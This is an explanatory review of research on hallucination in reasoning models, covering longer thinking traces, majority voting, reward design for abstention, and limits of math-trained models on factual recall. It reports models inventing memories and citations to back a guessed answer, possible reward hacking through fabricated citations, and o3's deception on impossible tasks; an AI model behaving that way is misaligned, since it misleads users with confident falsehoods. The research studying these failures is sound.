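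Thinking made little difference in a test that does not depend on stored facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' answers about a simulated grid world against its true state. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% with thinking off and 4.8% to 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% with thinking off and about 8% with it on. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to as much as 27.1%.

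### Longer thinking

Zhao and colleagues lengthened the traces in three ways, depending on the controls each model offered. Six models, including GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, have an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the other five, all open models, the researchers forced longer traces by adding "Wait", as Muennighoff and colleagues had done.

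Accuracy barely changed in most models when they reasoned for longer. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from nearly three times as many tokens. The two Gemini models were the main exceptions. They gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048.

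False answers often increased when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, they rose by about 15 points in GPT-5 mini as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. They also rose by 9 points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b. They fell in two models, by 4.4 points in Grok-3 mini and by over 12 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, although the latter still had a higher rate than some other open models.

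With GPT-5, a little thinking reduced false answers, but more thinking raised them again. Its false answers rose from 14.9% at low effort to about 24% at high effort, roughly the rate it had with thinking off. Its F-score stayed at about 52%, which implies an accuracy of around 44% at high effort. For every hundred questions, it therefore attempted about 12 more than at low effort, but gave only 2 or 3 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. Its net score was −4 with thinking off, about +26 at low effort and about +20 at high effort.

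A higher setting does not always produce a longer trace. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens from GPT-5.1 through an intermediary service. The service converted each limit into an effort level, and the model used 116 to 118 tokens every time. Comparing the three settings by name would have wrongly suggested that longer thinking made no difference. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the tokens each model actually used.

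### Why the number of false answers changes

To find out why longer thinking changed the number of false answers, Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model answered falsely at one effort level but not at another, and checked whether the other response was correct or an abstention. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new false answers were to questions on which it had abstained when it thought less. In Grok-3 mini, where longer thinking reduced false answers, 93% of the avoided false answers became abstentions and 7% became correct answers.

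These percentages are less informative than they look, because a model that gets very few questions right has few correct answers that could turn into errors, so nearly all its new errors must come from abstentions. For example, if a model got 4% right and abstained on 60%, abstentions would make up 94% of the responses that could turn into errors. Still, gpt-oss-20b's false answers rose by 25 points, far more than its few correct answers could account for, so it must have started attempting many questions it had declined before. On FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, over 85% of its new errors also came from earlier abstentions.

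One SimpleQA question asks when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the AI society AAAI. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b lists a few years in its trace, settles on 2012, notes that this is uncertain, and abstains.

At high effort, the model first lists 2008 and 2004 in its trace, then "maybe in 2005". It then writes a sentence it supposedly remembers reading, which announces the award in 2005. It describes an imagined entry on Mylopoulos's CV, then an imagined list on the AAAI website that includes his name. It repeatedly returns to the instruction to answer only when sure, each time adding another supposed memory that gives the same year. It ends the trace "fairly sure" and answers 2005. The right answer is 1993, which the model had ruled out early in the trace by stating that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001.

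None of these memories is independent evidence, because the model generated them all after proposing the year. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the amount of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. The correct answer was $3,000. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model's trace stopped before reaching a figure, and it abstained. With 512 tokens, the model cited CNN and The New York Times in its summarized reasoning as confirming a bond of $2 million, although it had no access to either.

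The researchers also measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort traces had over eight times as many tokens, the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens, although the researchers describe it as appearing earlier. Much more text follows the wrong answer's first appearance at high effort, which leaves the model more room to invent support for it.

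Cutting a reasoning trace short can also cause errors. One FRAMES question asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning stopped at the new birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, the larger budget reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's false answers mainly by replacing them with correct ones. Of the questions it stopped answering falsely, it answered 71.5% correctly.

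Longer thinking does not always make gpt-oss-20b less cautious either. When Jung and Gonen asked it about terms they had invented, it hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. But at medium and high effort, its traces often exceeded the token limit, and an unfinished response may contain no false statement to count.

### The limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why accuracy levels off. A model without search generates its trace from the question and its weights, so the trace cannot contain information about the answer that both of them lack. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and let *I* be the amount of information the weights hold about the right one. Then however long the model thinks, and however many answers it samples,

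chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

For a birthday that was missing from the training data, *m* is about 365 and *I* is zero, so the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. A random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the formula understates the difficulty. Abstentions count as failures, so the formula limits accuracy but does not by itself determine the hallucination rate. But if a model can get at most 12 of 100 such questions right and it answers 60 of them, at least 48 of its answers must be false.

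The limit matters much less when the weights hold the fact or the model can get it elsewhere. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised false answers by over 10 percentage points.

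### Newer models at different effort levels

AA-Omniscience has results for newer models at several effort levels. The table combines the March 2026 leaderboard with figures that Artificial Analysis reported in April for GPT-5.5, in September for Claude Fable 5.1, and in December for Claude Fable 5.2. The Fable 5.2 figures come from the harder version 1.1 of the benchmark, so they are comparable only with each other.

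| Accuracy | Off or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 40.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% | – | 37.7% | – | 43.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 14.2% | – | 15.5% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 15.7% | – | 21.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 47.1% | – | 55.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 56% | 57% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | – | 66% | 67% |
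| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 77% | 78% | 79% |

GPT-5 gained 9 points from minimal to low effort and 3 more from low to high, much as it did on SimpleQA. But Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points from low to high effort, and GPT-5.2 gained 6 from medium to extra high. With 6,000 questions, gains of that size are too large to be due to chance, so longer thinking can help a model recall facts, at least up to high effort. Above high effort, most gains in the table are about one point per level, and rounding makes even those uncertain.

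Fable 5.2 shows no sign of the rise in false answers that Zhao and colleagues found. Its net score goes from 64 at high effort to 65 at extra high and 67 at maximum, so its false answers stay at about 12% or 13% of all questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high on the September leaderboard, which is no clear change. These comparisons cover only the top of the effort range, so they do not test whether current models give more false answers at high effort than at low effort.

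### How a longer trace can go wrong

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (July 2026) studied facts that models misstate in a trace but get right when asked separately. It tested two small Qwen3 models on 2,500 problems. When the final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and judged whether that step contradicted the context or misstated a fact.

The version without built-in thinking gave a wrong final answer in 33.7% of cases. In 22.8% of all cases, the model misstated a fact it got right when asked separately. These errors accounted for about two thirds of the wrong answers, and 86% of those the judge traced to a factual error. Missing knowledge led to a wrong answer in only 3.8% of all cases. A second judge model produced similar figures.

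The researchers attribute these errors to interference from the surrounding text, but they may be partly random. If a model misstates a certain fact one time in ten, a second attempt will usually be right, whatever the context. Asking for the fact again in the same context would have distinguished between the two explanations. Another experiment supports interference more directly. When the researchers added irrelevant conditions to school mathematics problems, the thinking model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 81.5%, and the non-thinking model's accuracy fell by about as much.

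Under either explanation, longer traces have more opportunities for error. If each statement of a known fact has a 1% chance of being wrong, a trace with 10 such statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a trace with 50 has about a 40% chance. Later steps may correct some of these errors. The study did not vary trace length, so it does not measure how much harm the extra length does.

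Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using tasks they designed to make longer reasoning fail. In one task, the model must say how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With longer thinking, OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on the probability version and improved on the Python version.

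In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Giving it examples of students with their actual grades largely prevented this. On logic puzzles, models worked through the clues methodically in their shortest reasoning traces, while in the longest they tested many possibilities and kept doubting deductions they had already made.

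Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from a weaker comparison, in which Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to think, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest traces to 30% in its longest. The comparison is weaker because a trace may grow long when the attempt has already gone wrong. R1's accuracy did not fall this way on the same task when the researchers set the thinking budget themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both comparisons, which is better evidence that longer thinking itself lowered accuracy.

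These tasks are unusual, and Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. The errors are also mostly not false facts about the world. They still matter for factual questions because prompts often contain irrelevant material, such as search results only loosely related to the question. In ordinary tests, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that larger thinking budgets generally helped, though models sometimes failed questions they had answered correctly with less thinking. Many of these failures occurred because the reasoning trace reached its length limit. Others remained after the researchers excluded unfinished responses, particularly on the graduate-level science test GPQA.

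### Sampling many answers and voting

Zhao and colleagues also tried majority voting with up to 15 answers per question, which reduced false answers, but again mostly through abstention. When a 15-answer vote removed a false answer that Qwen3-8B had given on a single attempt at a SimpleQA question, it replaced that answer with an abstention 96.7% of the time and a correct answer 3.3% of the time. For GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, abstentions made up over 70% of such cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, where voting more often produced a correct answer.

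Voting can produce an abstention when a model's wrong answers are scattered. If 5 of 15 attempts end in "I don't know" and the other 10 name ten different people, the abstention wins. But if 8 of the attempts name the same wrong person, that answer wins, and more attempts make that result more certain.

This also explains why voting captures so little of the improvement that Gekhman and colleagues measured with pass@*k*. Pass@*k* requires only one right answer among the attempts, but voting requires the right answer to be the most common one. A model that names the right person in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong person in 40% will almost always succeed under pass@*k* and almost always fail under voting.

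### Better recall alongside more false answers

Thinking can improve recall and still increase false answers because its effect varies by question. The first few hundred thinking tokens probably doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA by recovering stored facts. The remaining questions are harder. Longer thinking still finds some of the answers, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show, but it also gives the model more opportunity to guess instead of abstaining.

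The number of false answers then depends heavily on when the model abstains, and a prompt can change that more than thinking does. With thinking on and an instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B got 30% of SimpleQA questions wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction, it got more than 90% wrong, and longer thinking did not consistently lower the rate.

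## Does training for reasoning teach models to guess?

How readily a model abstains depends on its training as well as on the prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct answer usually earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns, so a model trained this way should learn to guess.

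### When a guess pays

Suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above some confidence threshold *t*, set *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

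*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points from answering. With a 70% chance, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The net score has a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

The penalty also changes what DeepSeek's training method reinforces. The table uses a hypothetical example in which 16 attempts at a question produce 4 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions. It gives each attempt's advantage, which determines whether training makes that attempt more or less probable.

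| Attempts | Advantage without a penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +1.73 | +1.26 |
| 8 wrong | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| 4 abstentions | −0.58 | +0.70 |

The penalty makes training encourage abstentions, which it would otherwise discourage exactly as much as false answers. Correct answers still have the highest advantage, but the average advantage of the 12 answers is −0.23, so the model should move towards abstaining on this question.

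The penalty works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of success. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same threshold on a different scale and warns that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate is accurate.

### What Kalai and colleagues proved

Kalai and colleagues made the best-known argument that incentives cause hallucination, first in a September 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. Their mathematics mostly concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. They show that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

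Take a collection in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can sort them, because it assigns each a probability. Label a statement "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods, and "error" otherwise. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

rate of generated falsehoods ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabeled) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

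The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff. The inequality holds because both kinds of mislabeling are associated with the model generating falsehoods. A falsehood labeled "valid" has a high probability, so the model will often generate it. A truth labeled "error" has a low probability, but a calibrated model still gives the statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as the truths among them should have. Since falsehoods greatly outnumber truths below the cutoff, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

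Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result, uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. The theorem applies this idea to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It takes their share of all facts and subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* for a training set of *N* examples. If 20% of birthdays appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and 8% with a million.

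A finished model can fall below this minimum. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" states no falsehoods. The theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated in the sense of *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also note that rarity does not explain why models invent references, since books and papers are usually mentioned many times. They suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly.

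### What they argued

Later training may be able to teach models to abstain, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to choose models. They prove that guessing is the best strategy when a test gives no credit for abstaining, but their claim that this explains real models' behavior depends on an argument about how companies work. To support it, they examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's grading instructions may still score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

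They also tested how a remedy would affect leaderboard results. Four models answered SimpleQA with and without the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains unless the answers agree. The figures for wrong answers in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
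| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's false answers, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one. Without instructions to guess, o4-mini scored 20.6% on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to guess, o4-mini scored 20.2% and GPT-5-mini 21.8%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

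The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalizes a useful remedy. The researchers did not train any model under two different scoring rules, so the experiment doesn't show that scoring by accuracy made the models guess. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that hallucination comes from the design of language models and that no reward can remove it. They argue that a model must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is, not whether the model knows something. But they acknowledge that "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, so the disagreement is about whether a model can tell when to produce it.

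Results from Kalai and colleagues suggest that it can, at least in part. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When told always to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only 6 more right, or 9% of the additional answers. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from a system that checks a model's claims against a database and forces it to abstain if the check fails. That shows that looking things up helps, but not that rewards are useless.

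A more practical objection is that models may not follow a scoring rule even when told it. All four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention. Even when Moon stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether the models gave it. A high abstention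 rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording rather than any weighing of risks.

### Training on problems that always have answers

More direct evidence comes from experiments that measure abstention before and after reinforcement learning. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward, although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and on 8% afterwards. In some cases, abstention fell by more than 80%.

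The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make these by removing a necessary detail, making one vague, or introducing a contradiction. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the task is to find that number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the fact that the list starts at 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it noted that many lists would fit and abstained.

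The table compares the two kinds of training. SelfAware contains factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
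| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models abstained far more often, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP rose well above its initial 30%. The larger models also lost some accuracy on problems they could have solved. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

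Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the reward they used doesn't require this. Abstaining earned 1 point on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one, the same as a wrong answer. A model would therefore still do best by guessing when it is sure that a question has an answer, such as someone's birthday. The training rewards it for spotting flawed questions but not for admitting that it lacks a fact. The researchers also did not test answerable factual questions, so the model may have scored 99% on SelfAware partly because it had learned to abstain on anything unlike ordinary mathematics. About 13% of a sample of o3-mini's altered problems failed the researchers' check, so the training may sometimes have rewarded abstaining on a solvable problem.

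### Abstention across many kinds of question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in models that others had trained. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and they tested 20 models on it. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential. In one, the model has to work out how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. It could abstain by pointing out that the weight is missing. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

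Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They were more accurate on answerable questions, but they abstained less even in mathematics and science. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it. The models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers, so they sometimes wrote down a reason to abstain and then answered anyway.

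That 24% fall is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because both models' developers used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, not reinforcement learning. Imitating traces that always end in an answer could by itself make a model abstain less. In this respect, the result resembles Yao and colleagues' finding that models with only one stage of reasoning training lost factual accuracy.

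A better test of the reward's effect uses Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A larger version of Tülu showed the same pattern. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply earlier, during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples rarely included such questions.

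### Learning false facts from rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model specific false claims. When the final answer is right, training makes the whole reasoning trace more probable, including any false statements in it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* illustrates this with a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and still reaches the correct answer.

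To measure the effect, the researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on 3,609 questions about a collection of articles and stories. They extracted false statements from reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the model's own false statement and three other plausible but wrong answers. They then used these questions to test copies of the model saved before and after the training step that had rewarded the false statement.

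After that step, the models chose their own falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The models learned false statements just as well when the trace had retracted them. They retained most of what they had learned after a second pass over the data, and a common method of limiting how far training changes a model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

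The effect was strongest for hard questions, which may be due to how the advantage is calculated. In a group of 16 attempts, a correct attempt has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one, but only +0.58 if 12 are correct. Training therefore reinforces any false statements in a single correct attempt much more strongly. Correct answers to hard questions may also be more likely to result from luck.

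When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "None of the above", which was then the right choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the falsehood had been rewarded. Choosing this option differs slightly from saying "I don't know" to an open question, and a model that picks a falsehood from a list might not state it unprompted. But the models also assigned the falsehoods a higher probability as text after the training step, which supports the main result. The comparison with other questions does not fully isolate the effect of the reward, which would require comparing false statements from rewarded and unrewarded attempts at the same question.

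Training still raised accuracy, by about 3 points on new TriviaQA questions and 9 points on new questions about the articles and stories. So a model can learn to answer more questions correctly while becoming more likely to persist in some of its errors.

### Is the problem the method or the reward?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, and it doesn't inherently favor guessing over abstaining. Shi and colleagues used the same algorithm in two training runs and got opposite results by changing what earned a reward. According to Moon, researchers have seen models collapse into always abstaining when reinforcement learning allowed it. Moon also reports that in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with one fixed penalty for errors did better at high penalties than a system that applied a confidence threshold from outside. A single model that had to adjust to the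 penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly.

Learning a general rule for when to answer seems harder than learning to be cautious. Moon fine-tuned a version of the open model OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75, asking for a short reply raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 90%. The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the results show that a learned habit of abstaining can be fragile.

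Some evidence from outside mathematics also fits the incentive account poorly. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open models from several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in models with only pretraining to 56.7% after later training, and asking for sources raised it sharply in the later models. Naboulsi predicted the largest rise where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but the results did not show this. The later models may just have been better at following an instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

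Results from recent models suggest that a model can reason well and still be willing to abstain. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon is far less likely than Claude Fable 5.2 to guess when it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do impossible tasks, and it was far less deceptive than o3 when tested on such tasks. Current models can also be good at spotting flawed problems. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes a test with engineering problems whose specifications were impossible to meet. When the models were not warned about such flaws, GPT-6-Luna was the only GPT model tested that missed 4 or more of the 38.

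These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning inevitably produces a model that guesses. They do not show how much of the difference between Argon and Fable 5.2 comes from the reward, because neither Google nor Anthropic has published all the rewards it used, and the two models differ in many other ways.

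## Why does strength in mathematics and coding not ensure factual reliability?

A reasoning model can solve an equation it has never seen, because the equation contains everything needed to solve it. But it cannot work out where a particular farm was or what year someone won an award if its weights do not hold that fact and it has no way to look it up.

### An equation and a farm

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave two models a problem about imaginary objects. Ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and one goolee, and two treeks and one goolee weigh as much as one squig. How many treeks weigh as much as one squig? With *T*, *S* and *G* for the three weights, the problem becomes

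10*T* = 3*S* + *G*

2*T* + *G* = *S*

The second equation gives *G* = *S* − 2*T*. Substituting this into the first gives 10*T* = 4*S* − 2*T*, so 12*T* = 4*S* and *S* = 3*T*, which means a squig weighs three treeks. Anyone can check this by substituting *T* = 1, *S* = 3 and *G* = 1, which satisfy both equations. A wrong answer contradicts the problem; if a squig weighed four treeks, a goolee would weigh two by the second equation, and the first would become 10 = 14.

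The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues wrote for AA-Omniscience include a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. A model that can't recall the case can infer that the farm was probably in Arkansas, which has 75 counties, and it might favor the rural ones, but the question gives it no way to narrow the choice further. The right answer is Faulkner County, but the sample wrong answer, Polk County, fits everything in the question equally well.

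Rechecking therefore helps more with math problems than with factual questions. One of the models that Huan and colleagues tested derived *S* = 3*T*, expressed doubt, and derived it three more times before trying some numbers. The repetition was wasteful, but each pass tested the answer against the two equations. When gpt-oss-20b kept returning to 2005 as the year of John Mylopoulos's award, it had nothing to test the year against and only added more invented memories.

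Practice on thousands of math problems also prepares a model for new ones, because the method that solves the treek problem solves any similar pair of equations. Learning that the farm was in Faulkner County, however, helps with almost no other question.

Like mathematics, code can be checked, because a computer can run it. Even some factual questions about software can be checked this way. Running one line of code would settle the AA-Omniscience question about deleting super.prop, but it wouldn't help with the question about the county.

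### What an outside checker adds

A reliable checker lets a model succeed even when most of its attempts fail, because the checker can pick out one correct proof among a hundred wrong ones. If the answer to a factual question is one of 75 counties, a model could list them all and be sure to include the right one, but nobody could tell from the list which one it was.

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean to check proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Once someone has rewritten a proof as Lean code, Lean verifies every step. The code can draw on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. If a model invents a theorem and relies on it, Lean rejects the proof unless the code also proves the theorem or explicitly assumes it. No researcher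 can personally verify every result, as *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out, so without such a tool mathematicians must often take results on trust.

OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, some checked and some not. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* notes. None of the three had Lean code. Three withdrawals are too few to compare the two groups, since chance alone would put all three among the papers without Lean code about one time in six. But Lean catches this kind of mistake, however convincing the surrounding text is.

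Lean does not check whether the code states the theorem that the paper is about. Xena, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that the code for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A person has to compare the code with the paper to discover this, much as one would check a summary against its source.

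### Does mathematical training carry over to other tasks?

Practice at mathematics might still make a model more reliable in general. Huan and colleagues looked for such an effect in more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, comparing each with the model its developers had started from. They used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning, and four they called "non-reasoning", such as following instructions. Their measure of transfer is

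transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

All nine listed models trained with supervised fine-tuning scored below zero on the non-reasoning tests, meaning they got worse at them as their mathematics improved. Five of the six trained with reinforcement learning scored above zero.

These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows their accuracy on six of the tests.

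| Test | Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science, multiple choice | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams, multiple choice | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA | Questions about a supplied passage | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
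| HaluEval | Spotting hallucinations | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

None of the 12 tests measures closed-book recall. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize a hallucination in a text, not whether it avoids producing one. HeadQA comes closest, but it lists the possible answers, and a model may recognize an answer it could not have produced. Reinforcement learning quadrupled the model's score on AIME but raised its score on HeadQA by less than 3 points.

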